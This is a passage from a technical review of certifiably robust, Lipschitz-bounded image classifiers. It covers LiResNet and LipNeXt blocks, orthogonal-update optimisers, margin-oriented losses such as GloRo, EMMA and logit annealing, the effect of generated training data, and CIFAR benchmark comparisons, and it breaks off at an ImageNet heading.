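A penalty can support a certificate if training measures the norms instead of assuming that they have reached a target. GloRo, a training method whose loss is described in the next section, multiplies the norms of all layers to get a bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant, and its loss rises when the margins are too small for that L. The certificate divides the margin by the computed L, so the network need not be 1-Lipschitz. This works only if the bound for each part of the network is reasonably tight, which it isn't for ordinary residual blocks.

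A residual block computes x + g(x), where the branch g usually contains two or three layers with activations between them. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, point out that this is exact only if the branch's output points in the same direction as the input. In high-dimensional spaces, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. If a change of length 1 in the input causes a perpendicular change of length 1 in the branch, the sum has length √2 while the bound allows 2, and these overestimates multiply with depth.

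In LiResNet (linear residual network), each residual branch is a single convolution with no activation. The block x + Wx is then linear, and its exact Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of I + W. If W = −0.5I, the block halves its input, so the constant is 0.5, while the usual bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Over twelve such blocks, the true constant is about 0.0002 and the usual bound is about 130.

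The sum is also a convolution. Its kernel is that of W with 1 added to the central weight from each channel to itself. Power iteration can therefore estimate the block's norm by alternately applying this convolution and its transpose.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that GloRo computes the norms as part of the forward pass. The estimate depends on the weights through an ordinary convolution, so gradient descent on the loss can also lower the norm. But if power iteration underestimates the norm of each of twelve blocks by 1%, the true product of the norms is about 13% larger than the estimated product. The final certificate therefore needs many more iterations than a training step, or an upper bound from a method such as Gram iteration.

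The network applies MaxMin, its nonlinearity, to each block's output. Without it, all the blocks would merge into one linear layer. A linear block can represent only what a single convolution can, but when its initial weights are small, it leaves the image nearly unchanged, whereas aDIY convolution with small weights would shrink it to almost nothing. Gradients therefore pass through many blocks more easily. On CIFAR-100, Hu, Zou and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose with depth for LiResNet but not for BCOP, SOC or Cayley networks.

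LiResNet's gains also level off. According to the 2023 follow-up, they diminish beyond about a dozen blocks with 512 channels, a size at which the network still cannot fit even the CIFAR-10 training images completely. Hu and colleagues suspect that the remaining looseness in each block's bound accumulates and makes training hold deep networks back too much. They kept the penalty for the convolutions and added eight orthogonal dense layers with 2,048 neurons each. To build these, they start from a free matrix V and factor VVᵀ as CCᵀ, where C has zeros above its diagonal (the Cholesky decomposition). The matrix C⁻¹V is then orthogonal because

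(C⁻¹V)(C⁻¹V)ᵀ = C⁻¹(CCᵀ)(Cᵀ)⁻¹ = I.

It typically takes half as long to compute as the Cayley transform. They apply the formula to I + V instead of V so that these layers also start close to the identity.

### Descent on the set of orthogonal matrices

An optimiser can also keep a matrix exactly orthogonal without a penalty. Cisse and colleagues rejected this approach as too computationally demanding for neural networks.

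An ordinary gradient step replaces W by W − ηG, where G is the gradient and η the step size, and this generally destroys orthogonality. The only small changes that preserve it are rotations of W. To first order, these have the form WA with a skew-symmetric matrix A, so the set of all WA is called the tangent space at W. The optimiser therefore works in two stages:

1. It projects the gradient onto the tangent space by computing A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).
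2. It replaces W by W · exp(−ηA).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, as in SOC, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too.

For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity, let G have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let η = 0.1. An ordinary step gives a matrix with singular values 1.006 and 0.806. The projection instead gives A, with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the exponential rotates W by 0.1 radians (5.7°). The exponential is necessary because a straight step along the tangent, I − 0.1A, stretches every vector by a factor of 1.005, which would compound to 1.64 after 100 such steps.

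A retraction is a rule that returns a tangent step to the set in a suitable way. The exponential, the Cayley transform and the polar factor can all serve as retractions. Reparameterised layers use the same formulas, but here the optimiser applies them to the update, once per training step. The network contains only the resulting matrix W, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the formula.

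*Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (Grishina, Smirnov and Rakhuba, 2025) speeds up the polar retraction. Its iteration has the same form as the Björck step, a multiple of W minus a multiple of WWᵀW, but the two coefficients are chosen to suit the range of the singular values. If the singular values lie between 0.5 and 1, one classical step leaves an error of up to 0.31, and the best coefficients reduce that maximum to 0.086. The range is easy to find after a tangent step, which never produces a singular value below 1. The faster iteration can overshoot 1, while the classical one approaches it from below, so stopping the faster one early can leave a matrix with a norm slightly above 1.

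In a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, one pass took 35.0 seconds without constraints, 45.1 with this retraction and 71.2 with a Cayley retraction. Clean accuracy was 94.7%, 95.8% and 95.8%, respectively. However, Grishina and colleagues constrained the flattened kernels, so their 3 × 3 layers can still have spectral norms of up to 3. They measured only clean accuracy and time.

No comparable step is known for small convolution kernels. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it is an open question whether any retraction can act directly on such a kernel and preserve the 1-Lipschitz property. As with singular value clipping, correcting the kernel generally makes it as large as the image, and cropping it breaks the constraint.

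### The LipNeXt block

LipNeXt avoids the problem by learning only square matrices. Since a length-preserving convolution on a single channel can do no more than shift the image, Hu and colleagues let fixed shifts move information between pixels and leave the learning to matrices that mix the channels within each pixel. One block computes

Z = σ(M · Rᵀ · S(R · (X + p)) + b).

Here X is the stack of channels, and R and M are orthogonal matrices with a row and a column for every channel. The steps are as follows:

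1. Add a trained number p to all channels at each pixel, which tells the network where the pixel lies.
2. Mix the channels with R.
3. Apply S, which moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one pixel, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right, with circular padding. Three quarters of the channels stay in place.
4. Undo the first mixing with Rᵀ.
5. Mix the channels with M and add the bias b.
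6. Apply the activation σ, which replaces three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

The block is 1-Lipschitz because adding p or b, multiplying by the matrices and applying the shift all preserve distances, and taking absolute values never increases them. The activation is closely related to MaxMin, which can be computed by rotating a pair of channels by 45°, taking the absolute value of one of them and rotating back. This works because the larger and smaller of two numbers are half their sum plus or minus half their absolute difference.

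Without the shift, Rᵀ would cancel R and the first mixing would have no effect. The shift lets R determine which combinations of channels move. If R turns two channels into their sum and difference and S moves only the difference, the result is the two-channel example that BCOP's construction started from. In general, steps 2 to 4 are equivalent to a convolution with a plus-shaped kernel of five weight matrices, each a projector like those in BCOP, but LipNeXt never forms this kernel. Training can change which directions in channel space move, but not how many, and each block reaches only one pixel further.

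The network ends by reducing each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values. This step also never increases distances. The overall layout comes from LiResNet. The network could not use attention, which mixes positions in transformers, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### A shortened exponential

Computing a full matrix exponential for every matrix at every step would take too long. But large networks train with small steps, around 0.001, so the matrix in the exponent, here again called A, is usually small. Hu and colleagues cut the series off according to its size, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

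| Size of A | Approximation of exp(A) |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | also A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | also A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

SOC needs a longer series because its exponential has to build the whole layer, while the exponential here only describes a single update. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

The shortened series produces a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. The shortest version lengthens vectors by at most 0.00002% per step within its range, and the two longer versions shorten them. After 1,000 steps, the excess could reach 0.02% per matrix, or about 2% for the whole network of 32 blocks with three multiplications each. The program therefore computes the singular value decomposition of every matrix at the end of each pass through the training images and sets all singular values to 1, which gives the nearest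 orthogonal matrix.

A second measure reduces the noise of individual steps. Lookahead, an existing technique, periodically averages the current weights with earlier ones. But the average of two different orthogonal matrices isn't orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a 90° rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the recent updates, returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the sum as a single rotation.

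The optimiser is a version of Adam, which divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a measure of its recent size. In a skew-symmetric matrix A, entries mirrored across the diagonal differ only in sign, so this division keeps the matrix skew-symmetric. This works only if Adam receives A. The paper's general formula is correct, but its printed algorithm gives Adam the projected gradient WA, which is generally not skew-symmetric.

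### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component at a time. Hu and colleagues did this for a LipNeXt with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Change | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| No shifts | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| All channels shifted | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| No correction after each pass | 84.8 | 72.3 |
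| No Lookahead | 84.4 | 72.4 |
| No position information | 84.3 | 72.1 |
| MaxMin as activation | 84.4 | 72.7 |
| Absolute value on every channel | 84.3 | 72.5 |

Only the shifts make a large difference. Without them, the blocks treat every pixel separately, and clean accuracy falls by 22.8 points. Moving all the channels is also harmful, perhaps because no channel then preserves a feature's original position, as Hu and colleagues suggest. The other changes lower certified accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The paper's table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so chance may account for part of these smaller differences.

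The correction after each pass makes a difference of only 0.9 points, but it matters more for the certificate. Without it, the matrices can drift away from orthogonality, and a certificate would need a separate check of their norms.

The ablations don't show how much the optimiser contributes to accuracy. Measuring this would require training the same blocks with reparameterised matrices, for example from the Cayley transform, and comparing the results. The practical advantage is clearer, since LipNeXt trains reliably with 16-bit numbers. When Hu and colleagues tried 16-bit training for LiResNet on ImageNet, some calculations overflowed, so they had to use 32-bit numbers.

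### Orthogonal updates

Muon, a recent optimiser, makes its updates approximately orthogonal but does not constrain the weights. It averages the recent gradients of a weight matrix, replaces the average with an approximation of its polar factor, and moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the result. This suits a dense layer because, among all updates whose spectral norm stays within a given limit, the polar factor gives the largest predicted decrease in the loss.

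Standard versions of Muon orthogonalise a convolution's flattened kernel. Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong for Convolutions, but Empirically Effective*, tested this with gradients from a CIFAR-10 network. They found that the resulting 3 × 3 updates, as convolutions, had average spectral norms between 2.9 and 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.

Their alternative, Conv-NS (convolutional Newton–Schulz), is so far the closest thing to a retraction for small kernels. It carries out the Björck step by merging kernels, as BCOP does. One step turns a 3 × 3 kernel into a 7 × 7 kernel, and Conv-NS crops the result back to 3 × 3. Boissin and colleagues proved that, at stride one, a cropped step is exactly a gradient step on a penalty like the one used in Parseval networks, but applied to the true convolution instead of the flattened kernel.

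Cropping can raise the norm above 1 even if the step before it did not, so the bound is not guaranteed. To counter this, the program multiplies the kernel by a damping factor of about 0.9 in each round, but after ten rounds the norm was still 1.14 for random kernels and 1.28 for gradients from early in training. If the iterates stay bounded and the steps are small enough, the method converges to a point where the penalty has zero gradient, but the kernel there may not be orthogonal.

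More accurate orthogonalisation did not improve training. After eight passes through CIFAR-10, validation accuracy was 94.0% for Muon with either flattened kernels or Conv-NS, and 91.3% for ordinary gradient descent. A ResNet-50 trained for 30 passes through ImageNet reached 74.8% with flattened kernels, 74.5% with Conv-NS and 70.3% with gradient descent. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why Conv-NS did no better on CIFAR-10, because Boissin and colleagues tried 1,000 settings for it and used existing, well-optimised settings for the flattened version.

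They also varied the number of Conv-NS rounds in networks trained for a single pass through CIFAR-10, with a separately tuned step size for each number:

| Rounds | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, % | 84.9 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.1 |

A possible explanation is that orthogonality is too strict a requirement for an update. Limiting the update's effect on the layer's output only requires a spectral norm of at most 1. For dense matrices, the best update under this limit is orthogonal anyway, but for small kernels it may not be.

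For example, suppose the gradient for a one-channel kernel is (1, 1, −1), and the predicted decrease in the loss is the dot product of this gradient with the kernel that the optimiser subtracts. On a long row of pixels, an orthogonal kernel has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1, so its predicted decrease is at most 1. The kernel (0.354, 0.707, −0.354) also has spectral norm 1, but its predicted decrease is 1.414. Its singular values range from 0.707 to 1, and forcing them all to 1 would reduce the predicted decrease by almost a third.

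The networks in the Muon study have no certificates. Muon limits how far each step can move the weights, but many small steps in the same direction can still produce a layer with a large norm. The results concern the speed of ordinary training, so they do not contradict the benefit of orthogonal weights in certified networks.

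## Which losses and data make the certificates large?

A known Lipschitz constant makes a certificate valid but not necessarily large. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, and the size of the margin depends on what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

log(1 + Σ e^(zᵢ − zₜ)),

where zₜ is the score of the correct class t and the sum runs over the other classes i. With two classes, a margin of 5 already brings this loss down to 0.007, so training gains almost nothing by enlarging it further. If L = 1, that margin certifies a radius of 3.5. If L = 128, it certifies only 0.028.

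Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained bounded versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several fixed values of L. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 |

At L = 128, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 25.6, far beyond the point where larger margins stop reducing cross-entropy noticeably. At L = 1, it requires a margin of only 0.2, where the two-class loss is still 0.60, so training keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient and does less to correct images that the network still misclassifies.

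### Hinge losses, offsets and temperature

The hinge loss states the desired margin directly. If M is the margin of an image, the loss is

max(0, m − M),

which rewards margins up to m and ignores anything beyond. Setting m = √2 · L · r aims for a radius of r. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, also study a variant called HKR, −M + α · max(0, m − M), which rewards every increase in the margin but gives extra weight to margins below m. With α = 0, training maximises the average margin alone. They prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong on almost half of all inputs even when the two classes do not overlap.

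Cross-entropy can aim for a chosen margin too, if one subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature T:

log(1 + Σ e^((zᵢ − zₜ + ξ)/T)).

Prach and Lampert introduced a loss of this form with their AOL layers. The correct class's score must now exceed another class's by ξ just to count as tied with it. The temperature T sets how abruptly the incentive to widen the margin fades beyond ξ, and as T approaches zero, T times the loss approaches the hinge loss with m = ξ. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying L by 1/T, so the trade-off for a 1-Lipschitz network with T = 0.25 is the same as for the network with L = 4 in the table.

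### GloRo and EMMA

GloRo builds the certificate into the loss. Leino and colleagues introduced it in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), where the network gets an extra class, written ⊥, that means "not certified". If j is the predicted class and ε the target radius, the score of the extra class is

z_⊥ = max (zᵢ + ε · Kⱼᵢ) over all i ≠ j,

where Kⱼᵢ bounds how fast the difference between scores j and i can change. If z_⊥ is below zⱼ, no other class can overtake j within the radius. Training applies cross-entropy to all the scores, including the new one.

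The extra score depends on only one rival, the one closest to winning. Hu and colleagues found in their work on LiResNet that this rival often changes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it differed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images early in training, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Pushing one class down may let another take its place. Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), therefore raises every rival at once:

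log(1 + Σ e^(zᵢ + εᵢKₜᵢ − zₜ)).

Here εᵢ is the radius that the network can currently certify against class i, limited to between 0 and ε. If class i scores higher than the correct class, εᵢ is zero and the term is the same as in ordinary cross-entropy. The program treats εᵢ as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise class i's score would cancel out.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 1.20 and two other classes 1.10 and 1.05. The certified radius is 0.10/√2, or 0.071. The target radius ε is 36/255, so εK is 0.20 with K = √2.

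- **GloRo** gives the extra class a score of 1.10 + 0.20 = 1.30. This exceeds 1.20, so the network outputs "not certified", and the loss is 1.35. Lowering the first rival's score reduces the loss at a rate of 0.52, and lowering the second's at a rate of only 0.22, although the second is almost as close.
- **EMMA** raises both rivals to exactly 1.20, since neither margin has reached 0.20. The loss is log 3, or 1.10, and it falls at the same rate, 0.33, for both.

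EMMA's gain grows with the number of classes. Compared with a GloRo loss that balances clean and certified accuracy, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Logit annealing

Some earlier networks, including SOC and LOT networks, used cross-entropy minus γ · max(M, 0), a term called certificate regularisation. Its reward per unit of margin never fades, while that of cross-entropy does. Lai and colleagues argue that images with large margins then dominate training, and that the sudden start of the reward at M = 0 makes it unstable. Their logit annealing loss, designed to avoid both problems, is

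−T · (1 − pₜ)^β · log pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − pₜ)^β shrinks as the network becomes surer of its answer. For two classes, the table shows how fast the loss falls as the margin grows, with and without this factor:

| Margin | Without annealing | With annealing |
|---|---|---|
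| 0 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

In a ten-layer BRO network, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 63.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, both accuracies rose, with certified accuracy increasing from 26.3% to 28.1%. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with cross-entropy plus certificate regularisation, and 0.284 with logit annealing.

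The contribution of the annealing itself is less clear. Values of β from 1 to 7 all gave between 35.5% and 35.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-100. Lai and colleagues did not test β = 0, which would leave only the offset and the temperature.

### Letting training choose the constant

LiST (Lipschitz scaling training) adjusts L during training instead of fixing it at 1. Chiron and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images. After each training pass, they find the temperature T* that makes the network's probabilities best fit these images, then replace L by L/T*. L therefore falls when the network is overconfident (T* > 1) and rises when it is underconfident (T* < 1). L settles when T* reaches 1. The network is then roughly calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

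On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same constant, about 34.7. The resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy, far below the 62.1% certified accuracy of the network with L = 4. Calibration is a reasonable way to choose L, but it does not by itself favour large certificates. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1% but reduced clean accuracy to 76.9%.

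In separate runs without the offset, LiST reached 25.8% certified accuracy with all 50,000 training images and 37.6% with 10,000. The smaller training set lowered L to 15.7, which probably explains the increase. Dividing the scores by a temperature after training would not have raised certified accuracy, because it leaves every certified radius unchanged.

### Is capacity the limit?

Even well-tuned losses leave certified accuracy far below the clean accuracy of ordinary networks. Lai and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which describes how closely a set of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training images. Their argument uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of τ or more, and falls in a straight line in between. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average ramp loss on n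 training images is at least

P − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

P is the network's error rate on new images, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. Lai and colleagues bound R by L/τ times the average length ‖x‖ of the training images. A small L therefore keeps R low, which prevents the training loss from falling far below P.

This is a rearranged standard generalisation bound. It shows that a network of low complexity cannot do much better on its training images than on new ones, but not that P has to be high. The bound on R is also too loose to be useful here. A mid-grey CIFAR image has length 27.7, so with L = τ = 1 the bound on R is about 28, which puts the lower limit on the loss far below zero.

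Lai and colleagues also observed that no training image reached a margin above 2, even when they increased the reward for large margins. Limited network capacity could explain this, but so could the distance between images of different classes. If two such images are a distance d apart, their margins cannot add up to more than √2 · L · d, however large the network is.

Béthune and colleagues had already argued that bounded networks are no less expressive as classifiers. Dividing any network with Lipschitz constant L by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They also prove that, for essentially any division of the inputs into two classes, there is a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary. The signed distance to that boundary is one example. In an experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels for CIFAR-100 with 99.96% training accuracy.

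These results establish that the bound does not limit clean accuracy. The certificates can still be small, because dividing g by L also divides its margins by L, and any certificate must be small when the boundary runs close to the images. The loss therefore determines how much accuracy a network trades for distance from the boundary.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that changing only the loss can greatly change an architecture's clean and certified accuracy. Their loss divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, the overall scale of the scores has no effect, so the loss does not encourage larger margins, and the network reached 93.2% clean and 0.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. With t = 0.1, it reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

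Prach and Lampert also tested capacity directly. They trained a dense AOL network without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), using an offset of √2 and 3,000 passes. It achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at radius 1, but did much worse on the test images. This contradicts their earlier statement in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data generally seems harder than generalising. They now conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, though they expect larger training sets to require larger networks.

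### Why robust learning needs more data

Prach and Lampert constructed a family of problems in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of them. One further coordinate is tiny, and its sign also gives the class. An ordinary classifier can use this coordinate alone, but a small perturbation erases it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule one combination at a time. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, so no learning method averages more than 51% robust accuracy over the family, compared with 50% for guessing.

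CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this structure. Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them and removed the top 512, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified fewer than a tenth of its training images. The top 16 directions contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone generalised poorly, reaching 43% test accuracy.

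"Training Convolutional Networks with Provable Stability Bounds" measures the effect of data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. With long enough training, dense networks did about as well as convolutional ones, so the usual advantage of convolutions on small datasets seems largely absent here.

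### Generated images

More real CIFAR-10 images are not available, so several groups have used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, to generate additional ones. Altstidl and colleagues did so in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). Hu and colleagues first gained about three points this way with LiResNet, from 66.9% to 70.1% certified accuracy. In their follow-up, Hu and colleagues used a better generator and varied the mix of real and generated images in each batch:

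| Real to generated | Certified at 36/255, % |
|---|---|
| real only | 69.2 |
| 1:1 | 76.5 |
| 1:2 | 77.1 |
| 1:3 | 78.1 |
| generated only | 75.4 |

They had removed the 20% of generated images that a separate classifier scored as least likely to match their labels. That classifier had been pre-trained on 940 million outside images, so the filter brought some outside information into the training set. But it added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

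Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to capacity rather than to a lack of data. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its capacity on outliers and more on a robust boundary. Their table fits this explanation, but it also fits Prach and Lampert's, because the generated images make the training set much larger. Testing a set of generated images no larger than the original training set would help to distinguish the two explanations.

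Results from larger networks suggest that network size and data both matter. Prach and Lampert found that the benefit of generated images eventually faded unless they enlarged the network. When Hu and colleagues scaled up LipNeXt without extra data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, so they added generated images.

### Data against layers

Lai and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison between data and layer type. Without generated images, LiResNet reached 69.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10; with four million, it reached 78.1%. Their comparison of convolution types within one architecture also used these images. The following table sets these results beside other changes, all measured on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255:

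| Change | Certified accuracy, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Four million generated images for LiResNet | 69.8 to 78.1 | 8.3 |
| Eight dense layers added to LiResNet | 70.0 to 73.4 | 3.4 |
| Worst to best convolution type | 76.4 to 78.3 | 1.9 |
| Cross-entropy to logit annealing, BRO network | 62.1 to 63.4 | 1.3 |
| GloRo to EMMA, LiResNet | 66.2 to 66.3 | 0.1 |

The data made a difference of 8.3 points, more than four times the 1.9-point spread between convolution types. The true ratio may be higher, because the lowest figure, 76.4%, belongs to LOT, which had only two backbone layers. The four types that kept all twelve layers ranged from 76.8% for SLL to 78.3% for BRO. But the runs with generated images also used batches four times as large and no weight decay, so the data may not account for all of the 8.3 points.

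Four million extra images enlarge the training set 81-fold, or by more than six doublings. Certified accuracy rises by about 1.3 points per doubling. At five points per doubling, it would have risen by over 30 points in total. Generated images may improve accuracy less than real ones do, or additional data of either kind may help less at this level of accuracy.

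## How far have these networks got on real image tasks?

Published accuracies for certified networks are hard to compare because research groups choose different network sizes, training times, losses and data. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compared seven types of layer using the same architecture, loss and computing time.

### Seven layers on an equal budget

The comparison covers BCOP, Cayley, SOC, LOT, AOL, CPL and SLL. Prach and colleagues trained each network on one A100 graphics processor for 2, 10 or 24 hours. Because training time was fixed, networks with slower layers made fewer passes over the training images. The networks came in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified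 accuracy on held-out training images.

The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy across all sizes after 24 hours, in per cent at radius 36/255. Imagenette contains larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
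| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

On the three datasets of small images, the best layer depended on the size of the network. LOT led at the smallest size and SOC at the two largest. At the size in between, LOT led on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and SOC led by 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. LOT does not scale well. Its second-largest network fell to 58.7% on CIFAR-10, and its largest did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. On Imagenette, CPL led at every size tested.

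Larger networks were not always better, because they complete fewer passes in 24 hours. The second-largest size usually gave the highest certified accuracy.

The layers also differ in speed. CPL trained only slightly more slowly than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. AOL and SLL were nearly as fast as an ordinary convolution in small networks but fell behind in wide ones, where computing the scaling factors takes longer. Cayley, LOT and BCOP took far longer per pass, and their memory use grew fastest with width. When making predictions, only AOL and BCOP were as fast as an ordinary convolution.

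Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best compromise. They suggest SOC if computing time is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP if predictions must be fast. CPL is sensitive to the initial weights, however, and one of the smaller networks failed on CIFAR-100 because of numerical errors.

These results weaken the case for always preserving length. BCOP and Cayley preserve length and finished near the bottom on CIFAR-10, while CPL, which can shrink its input, came second. Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients in AOL, CPL or SLL. They suspect that how close a layer is to the identity when training starts matters more. CPL, SLL and SOC all add something to their own input, and AOL and LOT start as the identity, but BCOP and Cayley do neither. Layers far from the identity may do worse because MaxMin then reduces the variation in the signal from layer to layer. The pattern is not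 perfect, since SLL trailed LOT on all three datasets that both completed.

The comparison predates BRO, AOC and LipNeXt, and it leaves out LiResNet's regularised convolutions. In the later comparison by Lai and colleagues, which used LiResNet's architecture and generated data, BRO and SOC performed almost equally well.

### CIFAR from 2019 to 2026

Larger networks, longer training and generated images have raised the best results well above these figures. The table lists the main results at radius 36/255, in per cent.

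| Year | Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated data | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BCOP | – | no | 72.2 | 58.3 | – | – |
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 43.3 | 29.2 |
| 2021 | CPL | 236 | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 33.4 |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 | no | 77.1 | 64.3 | 48.8 | 35.2 |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 |
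| 2022 | SOC, improved | 40 | no | 79.1 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 38.5 |
| 2023 | SLL, corrected | 236 | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.8 | 36.7 |
| 2023 | Sandwich | 26 | no | – | – | 46.3 | 35.3 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | – | yes | 82.1 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 41.5 |
| 2023 | LiResNet with dense layers | 83 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 53.0 | 40.2 |
| 2023 | LiResNet with dense layers | 83 | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 50.1 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
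| 2025 | BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 63.6 | 55.2 |

In seven years, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 15 points without generated data and by 23 points with it. On CIFAR-100, the best network still certifies little more than half of the test images.

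LipNeXt owes most of its lead to its size. With 64 million parameters, its certified accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is a point lower. Making it four times as large adds another 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. The advantage at similar size is clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, where the small LipNeXt reaches 32.0% and a BRONet with 75 million parameters reaches 29.0%. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 35.0%, still below the 37.0% that Hu and colleagues reported in 2023 for LiResNet with dense layers and generated data.

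The ranking changes at larger radii. At 108/255, the AOL network certifies 49.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, the most of any network in the table trained without generated data, although its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. LipNeXt with 256 million parameters certifies 43.3% at this radius, less than the 45.9% for the version with 64 million. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses in large networks to robust overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely to certify new ones.

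Generated data mostly fixes this, but the largest LipNeXt helps mainly at the smallest radius. Going from 256 to 512 million parameters adds 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255, and only 0.6 and 0.7 points at 72/255.

### ImageNet at the standard radius

For years no Lipschitz method produced useful certificates on ImageNet. LiResNet was the first to do so, in 2023. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

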